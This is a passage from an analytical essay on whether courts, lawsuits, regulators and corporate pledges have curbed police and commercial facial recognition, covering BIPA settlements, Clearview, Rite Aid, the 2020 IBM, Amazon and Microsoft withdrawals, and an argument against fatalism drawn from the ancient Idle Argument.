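The European Court of Human Rights went further than the English courts in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro in 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures online and, the judges concluded, used facial recognition to identify him and then to locate him in the metro. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European judges found breaches of Articles 8 and 10. They objected that Russian law was vague, and also held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society.

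Moscow police went on using the metro cameras after the judgment. Russia had left the Convention in 2022 and had passed a law under which it would not carry out new judgments of this kind. The ruling may still matter in the countries that remain bound by the Convention, since their courts take Strasbourg judgments into account.

Buenos Aires has seen a longer halt. In 2019 the city began scanning passengers' faces on its underground railway to find fugitives, and within months police had held one man, Guillermo Ibarrola, for six days because of a mistake in the wanted list. The city turned the system off during the pandemic. In April 2022 a judge barred it from turning the system back on, after evidence emerged that officials had requested biometric records of millions of people, although only about 40,000 were wanted. That September another judge ruled that the city had introduced the system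 unconstitutionally, without the safeguards the law required. An appeal court agreed in 2023 and ruled that the system could restart only with working oversight and a study of possible discrimination.

### Why most rulings change the terms

None of these cases is known to have permanently ended a police use of facial recognition. They mostly set the conditions under which police could continue. How long the interruption lasted depended less on how strongly the judges worded their rulings than on who had to fix the problem. South Wales Police could correct its own documents and resumed using the technology within about two years. Buenos Aires also needed oversight bodies and an independent study, which a police chief cannot provide alone. In Russia, the authorities did not intend to comply with the ruling.

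The court cases lend more support to the view that societies can control the technology than to fatalism. The Bridges ruling led British forces to set clearer criteria and test for bias. The Metropolitan Police dropped some watchlist categories after Thompson and Carlo began legal action, though Thompson and Carlo later lost. Detroit's police accepted limits that they had not set themselves. But the Metropolitan Police also used its court victory to justify more cameras, which supports the prohibitionists' warning about safeguards.

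A finding that live scanning is disproportionate could end its use on ordinary high streets, which these cases have not done. The new cameras may make disproportionality easier to argue. Bridges complained of coming within range on two occasions. Someone who works on Oxford Street might be scanned on a hundred days a year, and judges would find it harder to call the effect on that person minor.

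## What lawsuits and regulators have done to companies' face databases

The Bridges and Thompson cases depended on whether the police had clear enough rules for scanning crowds. Companies in Illinois face a stricter rule, which requires them to get a person's written consent before making a faceprint. Lawsuits under that rule and similar ones have cost companies billions of dollars, but only some of the lawsuits have made a company delete faceprints or stop making them.

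### How the Illinois law works

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting this data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It may not sell the data at all. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data when the original purpose ends or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

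Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. A person who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater, plus legal fees. A judge can also order the company to change its behaviour. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a breach of the law is enough for a claim, so people don't have to prove that the company misused their faceprint. Because the law sets minimum damages, they also don't have to prove what a faceprint is worth, which is hard to determine. This helps with a weakness of retrospective anticipation, which works badly for harms that are hard to see.

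Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act does not apply to state and local agencies or to contractors working for them, so it doesn't stop Illinois police from running face searches. It also excludes photographs from its definition of biometric data, which has let companies argue that a faceprint computed from a photograph isn't covered either.

### Why the claims became so large

The damages are modest for one person but enormous in a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Facebook's "Tag Suggestions" feature computed faceprints from users' photographs to suggest who was in them. Illinois users sued in 2015, and one estimate based on Facebook's data put their number at about 6.9 million. If each of them recovered once, Facebook would owe

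6.9 million × $1,000 = $6.9 billion

for negligence, or $34.5 billion if it had acted recklessly. A 10% chance of losing the smaller sum is equivalent to an expected loss of $690 million, which is a strong reason to settle. Facebook paid $650 million. The judge thought it "a fool's errand" to put a percentage on a jury's verdict, so this shows the pressure on the company, not how the lawyers arrived at the price.

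The possible damages grew again in February 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company breaks the law every time it scans someone. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, had scanned its workers' fingerprints. It estimated that it could owe as many as 9,500 current and former workers more than $17 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023). If each worker could recover only once for the collection of a fingerprint and once for its disclosure, the total would have been between $19 million and $95 million, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Supreme Court Doubles Down on Liability for BIPA Claims*.

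The Illinois General Assembly changed the rule in August 2024 with *Public Act 103-0769*. A company that repeatedly collects a person's faceprint by the same method now commits one violation, for which the person can recover damages at most once. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, applied the limit to lawsuits already under way when the amendment passed. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) adds that the court treated the law's fixed sums as a maximum, so a trial judge can award less.

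Since the amendment, possible damages have depended on how many people a company scans, not how often. This barely affects the sum for Facebook, which already assumed one payment per person. Large claims continue. Young (2026) reported in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* that the Seventh Circuit had turned down Apple's appeal against class certification, so that case can go ahead. The $32.5bn would be $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

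### What Facebook, Meta and Google had to do

Three large settlements had very different terms, although two cost the companies almost the same amount. Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta between the first and second.

| Settlement | Payment | Change of practice | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and its Illinois users, approved 2021 | $650 million | Face recognition off unless the user turns it on | Faceprints of class members who did not consent |
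| Meta and Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion over five years | Meta must notify the state of activities that may fall under its biometric law | None |
| Google and Texas, 2025 | $1.375 billion | None | None |

Facebook's settlement improved because a judge rejected the first version, which offered $550 million and did not seem to require meaningful changes. Facebook then added $100 million and agreed to delete faceprints, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021). A product manager testified that the new default setting would apply worldwide. About 1.57 million people claimed a share, and each was due at least $345. The settlement passes the test of effect because Facebook had to delete faceprints and needed permission to make new ones. Later in 2021, it shut down face tagging.

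Texas passed its own biometric law in 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The state first sued under it in 2022, over a Meta feature that the company had already ended. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Meta said it had deleted the face data of more than a billion people in 2021. That left little to delete under the settlement. If Texas objects to a future Meta plan, the two sides have 60 days to try to resolve the dispute. The agreed judgment also forbids Meta to break the Texas law, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*. A breach would now violate a court order as well as the law.

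Google's settlement changed the least. It resolved complaints about location tracking and private browsing as well as faceprints and voiceprints, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money was for faces. Google said the settlement required no new product changes and that the complaints concerned policies it had changed long before, Michigan Public reported. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so the payment equaled roughly five days' profit.

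The Google settlement did not affect any face database that still existed. It may have discouraged other companies from starting one, but this is hard to confirm because companies rarely announce products they decide not to build. The contrast with Illinois suggests that the right to sue matters more than the size of the penalty, since nobody had to pay a penalty under the Texas law for thirteen years, even though it allows up to $25,000 per violation, five times the Illinois maximum.

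### Clearview and the ACLU

Clearview is a harder target than Facebook. It has no users whose goodwill it needs, and its whole business depends on faceprints made without consent. Before it faced lawsuits, it had given its software to more than 200 private organisations, according to Business Insider, and employees of Walmart, Bank of America and other companies had run thousands of searches.

The ACLU sued Clearview in Illinois in 2020 and settled in May 2022. The settlement bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals in the United States access to its database unless it complies with Illinois's biometric privacy law. It also bars access by government employees who aren't acting in their official capacity, according to The National Law Review. Until May 2027, Clearview may not serve Illinois state or local agencies, including the police. Illinois residents can ask the company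 to leave them out of search results. Federal agencies can still use the service, even inside Illinois.

The ACLU won a five-year ban on serving Illinois police even though the state's biometric law exempts government. It did so by suing the supplier, Clearview AI. A legal adviser to the state's police chiefs pointed out in ASIS International's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business* that the ACLU could not have won the ban by suing the Illinois government.

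The private-company ban has lasted more than four years. Under the order, published by the ACLU (2022), it lapses if a change in the law would let Clearview serve private customers. The 2024 amendment does not appear to do that, because it limited damages but kept the consent requirement. The ban has also worked, since Clearview now serves only government agencies and their contractors. But the company had announced in 2020 that it was ending its private accounts, so the settlement mainly made that promise enforceable. Some private searches may have moved to other services, such as PimEyes, a face-search site open to the public.

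### A settlement paid in shares

A separate class action sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in Clearview's database. The retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not afford a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The two sides therefore agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, payable if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval, or sell the stake.

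Lawyers for the class estimated Clearview's value at $225 million in January 2024, which made the class's stake in the company worth about $52 million. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If 100 million people had claimed equal shares, each would have received about 52 cents before legal fees.

The settlement put no new limits on Clearview. Public Citizen, a consumer group, represented two people who objected that victims were being asked to endorse the activity they were suing over. Victims' payments would have grown with Clearview's business, giving millions of people a small financial interest in more face searches.

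A serious argument for the deal was that if Clearview went bankrupt, the class might receive nothing and creditors might sell the database to a new owner. All eight original class representatives refused the deal. According to the lawyers who supported it, other lawyers had proposed either limiting Clearview's conduct with no payment to the class or continuing the case until the company went bankrupt. Bankruptcy might have shut the service down, but only if nobody bought it.

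A district judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit threw it out on 13 July 2026 because no representative had spoken solely for the people who were to get one share (Hamilton, 2026, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*). The judges did not object in principle to paying the class in equity or to leaving Clearview's business alone. They thought legislators should decide how to respond to worries about surveillance. The case returned to the district court, where a new settlement could again leave the database untouched.

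### Fines that Clearview has not paid

European regulators went further than American courts on paper. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for processing people's faces without a legal basis, and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, nearly half of what the class's lawyers estimated the whole company was worth.

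There is no public sign that any of the four regulators has collected the money. Clearview has no office or customers in the European Union and argues that EU law does not apply to it. It has also said it can't delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show where a person lives. The Dutch regulator said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that the company had ignored the fines.

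Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned both decisions in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview was monitoring people in Britain, but held that the law did not apply to a company whose customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have the power to act, because a private company can't claim the exemption that protects foreign governments. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider Clearview's remaining arguments.

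The fines and orders kept Clearview from building a European business, because a police force that bought the service would be using a database its own country's regulator had declared illegal. But they had little effect on Clearview's storage of Europeans' faces, which the regulators had ordered it to end.

### Whether Clearview's database shrank

Clearview's database had about three billion images in January 2020, and the company was advertising more than 50 billion by 2025, 404 Media reported. In 2026 FedScoop put the figure at more than 60 billion, a twentyfold increase in about six years. These are the company's own counts. They count pictures rather than people, so the number of people in the database has probably grown much more slowly. Clearview also tried to buy mugshots and Social Security numbers, but the deal collapsed.

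The lawsuits hurt Clearview for a while. Its government contracts "had dried up during the litigation", according to a court memo quoted by Biometric Update, but they have since returned. In September 2025 ICE signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million if the agency extends it for all three optional years. It was larger than ICE's previous Clearview contracts and covered a broad range of investigations, while the earlier ones had centred on child protection. In February 2026 Customs and Border Protection arranged to buy 15 licences for its intelligence staff. An Army special forces unit has also bought licences.

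Clearview has shifted from private customers, whom the settlement covers, to federal ones, whom it doesn't. The settlement probably didn't cause the federal demand, which grew with the government's immigration campaign, so the shift is weak evidence of displacement. It does show why the company could accept the ban. If a court shut Clearview down, some federal searches would probably move to the government's own databases, which Mobile Fortify already searches.

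### Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, imposed a much harsher remedy on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to warn staff about people it suspected of theft or other trouble. In December 2023 the Commission accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

According to the Commission, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it or keep track of false alerts afterwards. Staff had little training in how the system could go wrong, and they added poor pictures from security cameras and their phones to the watchlist. In one five-day period, a single picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles, more than any one person could have caused. Employees followed customers, accused them in front of friends and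 family, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. False alerts were more likely in shops where Black or Asian people were the largest group in the neighbourhood.

Rite Aid settled without paying a fine. It accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its shops. It also had to delete the photographs and videos it had collected for the system and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It had to tell other companies that had received the pictures to do the same.

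Rite Aid had already switched its system off in 2020, while Reuters was investigating it, so the Commission's order did not shut down a system in use. Nobody will learn whether the ban would have lasted, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025. The order also bound only Rite Aid, so rival chains could go on scanning their customers, whereas Portland's ordinance forbids all of them to do so. The case still matters to opponents of fatalism because the Commission used a general law against unfair business practices, without needing a new statute on facial recognition. However, a Commission with different priorities may not bring such cases.

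### What deletion removes

Deleting a company's face database comes closer than a fine or a ban to undoing a system already built, because it removes the part that took the longest to assemble, and the deletion doesn't expire. Fines and bans leave the database intact, so if a ban expires, the company can resume with everything it had before.

How close deletion comes to reversing the technology depends on whether the company has to delete the photographs, the faceprints or the trained network. Facebook's settlement covered only the faceprints. Facebook kept the photographs, so it could quickly have recomputed the faceprints. The lasting obstacle to doing so in Illinois was the need for consent.

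Rite Aid had to delete whatever it had created of all three kinds of material. A chain that did this and later started again would have an empty watchlist, and it could not go back to photograph the people it had listed in 2015. The order could not extend to the general face-matching software of Rite Aid's suppliers, which they had trained on other people's pictures. Deletion is also hard to check, because a file can be copied without anything going missing.

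Two years earlier, in 2021, the Commission had imposed the same remedy on Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to train face-matching software that it sold to other businesses. Everalbum had to delete the faceprints it had made without consent and the models it had trained on its customers' photographs. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new model that used none of those photographs, and it kept selling facial recognition.

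## Whether the companies that withdrew stayed out

Between 8 and 11 June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they were withdrawing from facial recognition sales to police. No court or regulator had forced them to. The announcements came about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and protests against police racism spread across the United States. The companies made quite different promises, and the differences have mattered a good deal since, though Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, treated the three announcements as one movement, much as Leslie did.

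### The promises of June 2020

The companies had known for some time that their software made more errors on some groups than on others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In a 2019 follow-up, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 31% for darker-skinned women in Amazon's software, Rekognition. Amazon replied, correctly, that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching faces, but later that year NIST found racial gaps in matching as well.

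IBM was the first to withdraw. In a letter to the members of Congress who had introduced a police reform bill, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that IBM no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and opposed using any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (IBM, 2020). Krishna called for a national dialogue on whether and how police should use facial recognition, but did not ask for a ban. IBM would continue to support its existing customers, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

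Two days later, Amazon said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules. Organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using the software. Fortune (2020) reported that Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called the pause a "public relations stunt" and predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving its algorithms and then lobby for weak regulation.

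Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". He also said that Microsoft had no such customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). He warned that Black Americans would not necessarily benefit if responsible companies simply left the market to less scrupulous ones.

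### IBM's British contract

IBM returned to police face matching within about three years of withdrawing. On 28 June 2023 it signed a contract for a British government platform that matches fingerprints and faces for immigration officers, the passport office and police. The Home Office's award notice (2023) lists five stages of work, the last of which is facial matching for law enforcement. The contract lasts five years, and the government can extend it by three, to 2031. IBM replaced Fujitsu, which had won an earlier contract in 2018 (ID Tech Wire, *IBM Selected to Take Over UK Home Office's Biometric Project*, 2023).

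In Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an IBM spokesman denied that the company had broken its word. The spokesman said the platform was not for mass surveillance, because it could not take in video and so could not pick faces out of a crowd. But the platform compares one face with many stored ones, and in September 2020 IBM itself called that type of system the "most likely to be used for mass surveillance".

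IBM's defence depends on the words "general purpose", which it never specifically defined, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. The original wording may also give IBM a second defence, since the company gave up general purpose *IBM* software. The algorithm for Britain's new national police search comes from Idemia, a French specialist, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025). If that search runs on IBM's platform, as the contract's last stage suggests, IBM will be running another company's face-matching software. It could then truthfully say that it no longer sells its own, but that would not help the people in the database.

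### Amazon's narrow pause

Amazon's pause on police use of its facial recognition software has lasted much longer than the year the company promised. Amazon extended it in May 2021 until further notice, Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. The moratorium was still in the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in May 2026.

Amazon announced a moratorium on "police use" of its facial recognition technology, but the pause covers less than that. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms and found that they did not include the moratorium on 24 June 2020. It appeared two days later and applied only to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations. Police may still use face comparison to find missing persons.

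Amazon's terms don't define "police department", so it is unclear whether the FBI is one. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, meant to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images and videos. The FBI would not tell Computer Weekly whether it could also use the face-matching functions. Amazon said that nothing in the government's disclosure showed a breach.

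Outsiders can't easily check whether Amazon is keeping to its moratorium on police use of Rekognition. A former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK police, which the company denied, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Leaked documents indicated that an Israeli military department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis with Rekognition, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. This would not break the moratorium, which covers only police, but AWS responded that it had no visibility into its customers' workloads. In a 2022 statement to shareholders, AWS had promised to suspend any customer it found breaking the rules. Without that visibility, it will rarely learn of violations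 unless somebody reports them.

### Microsoft's condition

Microsoft promised to wait for a national law, and Congress has not passed one. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that in September 2026 lawmakers reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without explicit authorisation. The bill would limit the government's own use, so it might not meet Microsoft's condition even if it passed.

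Microsoft has tightened its rules. In 2022 it began requiring customers to apply for access to its face-matching services and withdrew tools that guessed sensitive attributes, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. In July 2025 it still described use "by or for" US police departments as strictly prohibited. In 2024 it also barred police anywhere in the world from using its Azure OpenAI service for live face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

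The policy does not cover federal agencies. When Wilding asked about this in 2023, a spokeswoman pointed to a rule against use by state or local police. Emails that the ACLU published a week after Smith's pledge showed that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

As with Amazon, the evidence that Microsoft has complied comes mainly from the company itself. It is a little stronger in Microsoft's case because new customers must apply and be approved, which makes an accidental sale unlikely. Reporters also regularly request American police contracts, which are public records.

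### Facebook's deletion and Meta's return

Facebook went further than the other three companies by also promising to delete data. In November 2021 its parent company, by then renamed Meta, said it would shut down face recognition on the social network and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. Meta kept DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system, and a spokesman did not rule out using face recognition in future products. No outside body is known to have checked the deletion.

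Meta resumed face matching three years later for narrower purposes. In October 2024 it began testing software to detect advertisements that use celebrities' pictures to defraud people. The software compares the face in a suspect advertisement with the celebrity's profile pictures. Meta also began letting people locked out of their accounts prove their identity with a video selfie. It said it deleted the face data after each comparison. Reuters reported that the tests at first left out Britain, the European Union, South Korea, Illinois and Texas. In 2025 Meta extended them to Britain and the EU.

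These checks don't recreate the old system, which searched for people in everyone's photographs. Meta's plan for its smart glasses comes much closer. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was considering letting wearers identify people they were already connected to, or possibly strangers with public Instagram accounts, but not a tool that could name anyone. Wearers may be able to identify strangers without Meta's permission, as two Harvard students did in 2024 by linking a pair of Meta's glasses to PimEyes, a public face-search site.

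If Meta does launch the feature, its 2021 shutdown will have interrupted one use of facial recognition and ended another, automatic photo tagging.

### Ring's Familiar Faces

Amazon kept its moratorium on police use of its face recognition while adding face recognition to doorbells made by its subsidiary Ring. In 2021 Ring did not use Amazon's face recognition in its devices, according to CE Pro's *Amazon Extends Ban on Sharing Face Recognition with Police* (2021). In December 2025 Ring launched Familiar Faces in the United States. Owners who turn it on can name up to 50 people, and the doorbell then announces which of them is outside.

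To recognise a friend, the software has to analyse the faces of couriers, neighbours and children who come to the door, although only the owner has chosen to use it. Amazon says it encrypts the data and deletes unnamed faces after 30 days. Senator Edward Markey asked the company to abandon the feature before it launched.

A stronger reaction came in February 2026, after a Super Bowl advertisement showed Ring cameras across a neighbourhood searching for a lost dog. According to a Techdirt headline, Ring then ended its partnership with Flock Safety, a licence-plate camera company. The partnership would have let police who used Flock's software ask Ring owners for footage. Ring kept Familiar Faces, its facial recognition feature.

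The feature also gives police a possible way around Amazon's moratorium. Detectives can't run a suspect's picture through Rekognition, but a Ring owner could give them a video in which the software has already named the visitor. When Ring's Neighbours app arrived in Britain in October, Sampson (2026) similarly cautioned in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* that community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance.

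### Who supplied the police

Police had mostly bought facial recognition from specialist companies before June 2020, and they continued to do so.

| Supplier | Police use before June 2020 | Police use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | Live camera trials in London and South Wales | London's live cameras |
| Cognitec | Searches of Britain's Police National Database | Same database, with an updated algorithm from 2021 |
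| DataWorks Plus | Detroit's face searches | Detroit renewed the contract in September 2020 |
| Clearview | More than 600 agencies in the year to January 2020, by its own count | More than 2,400 agencies by August 2020, by its own count; later ICE and Customs and Border Protection |

Clearview's growth does not show that it took customers from the companies that withdrew. Microsoft had no US police customers, and IBM was not known as a major government supplier of the technology. Amazon never said how many police departments used Rekognition, but SiliconANGLE (2020) reported at least two, in Florida and Oregon. The Florida department, in Orlando, had already ended its trial in 2019, so the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, is the only police agency known to have lost a working system because of the three announcements.

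British police have increased their use of facial recognition. They ran more than half a million face searches on the national database between 2018 and 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, and now run more than 25,000 a month. At that rate, they would run another half a million in 20 months. When Amazon extended its pause, the ACLU (2021) said the threats from police use were "identical" to those of a year earlier.

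Amazon's withdrawal may still have mattered because it kept a very cheap product off the market. Washington County had paid Amazon about $700 to upload its first photographs and then about $7 a month for searches. Detroit had agreed to pay DataWorks Plus about $1 million over three years, though for a larger system that could also scan live video. If Amazon had kept selling at those prices, many small police departments might have bought their own face searches. The number is unknown, since they could also try Clearview or ask a neighbouring force to run searches for them.

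Axon, the body-camera maker that Leslie cited, also came out against facial recognition in 2019, as Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition* recounted. Unlike IBM or Microsoft, Axon sells mainly to police, so holding back meant giving up a product that its main customers might want. About six years later, in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people.

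### Why they withdrew, and which retreats lasted

Reputation best explains the timing of the June 2020 announcements. In 2018, Amazon's employees asked it to stop selling to police, and on 27 May 2020 its shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Shareholders rejected the proposals, but Amazon halted police use two weeks later, at the height of the protests. The earlier pressure had not been enough alone, but it probably helped by giving Amazon a ready-made demand to meet.

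After IBM announced its withdrawal, the other companies also risked looking worse by comparison. *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (Larsen, 2021) describes how organisations gain legitimacy by copying one another, which is consistent with three companies making announcements within four days.

Legal risk does not explain the June 2020 announcements well. The Illinois biometric law exempts government agencies and their contractors, so selling to police carried less risk under that law than selling to shops, yet Amazon and Microsoft stopped only their police sales. Legal risk is a more plausible explanation for Facebook, which shut down face tagging in the same year that a judge approved its Illinois settlement, although its announcement cited public concern and unclear regulation.

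The companies gave up little revenue by withdrawing. The head of a face-scanning company told Digital Trends' *Experts* that IBM probably had little stake in the business, and another executive said well-known companies had more reputation to lose than the little-known firms that supply governments. Both worked in the security industry and had an interest in the answer, and IBM did not reply to questions about its investment. But Microsoft's lack of police customers and Amazon's $7 a month support the same conclusion.

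The promises that lasted were narrow and cost little to keep. Amazon and Microsoft each gave up one group of customers and wrote the restriction into their terms. IBM made a broader moral commitment in vaguer words, but later accepted a £54.7 million contract. This is a small sample, and Amazon and Microsoft may never have faced an offer that large.

State and local laws still limited where the companies offered facial recognition after they returned to it. Meta excluded Illinois and Texas from its fraud checks in October 2024, less than three months after its $1.4 billion settlement with Texas. When Ring launched Familiar Faces a year later, Amazon did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon.

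## Whether fatalism is justified, and what it does to people

Fatalists can cite IBM's return to police face matching, and their opponents can cite Amazon's lasting pause on police use. But fatalism needs an argument beyond a run of defeats, however long, and the best-known such argument is more than two thousand years old.

### The Idle Argument

Greek philosophers called it the Idle Argument because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all. Cicero set it out in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English, using the example of a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

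1. If fate has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The fatalist argument about facial recognition has the same form as the argument that a patient who is fated to recover has no reason to call a doctor. If police are fated to be scanning the streets in ten years' time, the argument goes, they will be doing it with or without a ban, so there is no reason to pass one.

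Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything but still rejected the argument. He pointed out that many events can't happen without others. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he has an opponent", because nobody can wrestle alone. Similarly, a patient may recover only because a doctor came. Fate would then have settled both the visit and the recovery, and Chrysippus called such events co-fated.

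The first two premises wrongly move from what will happen to what would happen if you acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Chrysippus's reply "exactly right" if the argument is meant to show that our actions have no effect. It adds that fatalism might still cause problems for the idea of rational deliberation in some other way.

Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, disliked Chrysippus's reply and argued instead that if earlier causes produce everything, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. This is an argument against fate, so it doesn't support the conclusion that acting is pointless. The dispute continues, and *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the Idle Argument as a sound objection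 to the Stoics.

### Why strict determinism would not make a ban pointless

The modern counterpart of Stoic fate is determinism by natural law, which counts people's beliefs, speeches and votes among the causes of what happens.

Milwaukee's police chief banned facial recognition within a day of a crowded public meeting. If determinism is true, that order was settled long before, but the residents' decision to attend was still one of its causes. A fatalist has to make the much stronger claim that the chief would have given the same order if nobody had come.

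The two views can be written out for any action A and outcome O:

- **Determinism:** the past fixed whether people would do A, and it fixed whether O would happen.
- **Fatalism:** O happens if people do A, and O happens if they don't.

Determinism doesn't entail the second half of the fatalist's claim. It implies that people were always going to do what they did, but leaves open whether O would have happened if they hadn't.

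Philosophers use "fatalism" in a stricter sense, to mean that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. According to *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, this doctrine does not claim that human action has no effect. Someone who holds it can agree with Chrysippus that taking precautions may save your life. In either sense, fatalism gives a resident no reason to skip a council meeting on facial recognition unless it also includes the claim that the meeting can't affect anything.

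### Three beliefs in one feeling

Fatalism about facial recognition is the belief that nothing we do changes how much it is used. People who feel that the technology is here to stay may believe this, or they may believe only that the know-how will not vanish or that some people will misuse it.

The know-how is almost certainly permanent, but as the case of CFCs showed, that settles very little about use.

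Somebody will also almost certainly misuse facial recognition, even under a law that works well. If 1,000 organisations have the software and each has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, about ten will do so, and the chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A law that cut each organisation's chance to 0.1% would reduce the expected number of cases from ten to one, but there would still be a 63% chance of at least one. Newspaper readers would probably still see a scandal in most years and might conclude that the law had failed, although it had prevented nine cases in ten.

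Evidence from the last few years contradicts the remaining belief, that nothing changes how much people use the technology. Minneapolis police are known to have run far fewer searches after their city's ban, and Amazon did not offer Ring's face recognition in several places with strict laws on it. Fatalists would have to explain why places with different rules ended up with different amounts of scanning.

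A person can reject fatalism and still be pessimistic. They might think that bans cut police searches by only a tenth and aren't worth the political effort, or that bans work for five years and then collapse. These are claims about whether bans are worth the effort and how long they last, and better evidence could change them.

### What surveys find about resignation

Joseph Turow, a communications scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent years measuring resignation, a feeling close to fatalism. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed 1,506 American adults. They found that 58% were resigned, meaning that they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. This contradicts the marketing industry's explanation that people hand over data because they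 think discounts are a fair exchange.

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, gave the name "digital resignation" to what happens when people want to control the information companies hold about them but feel unable to. They call it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Their examples include privacy policies full of jargon and the name "privacy policy" itself, which suggests protection when the document may describe the opposite. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much of the feeling companies cause.

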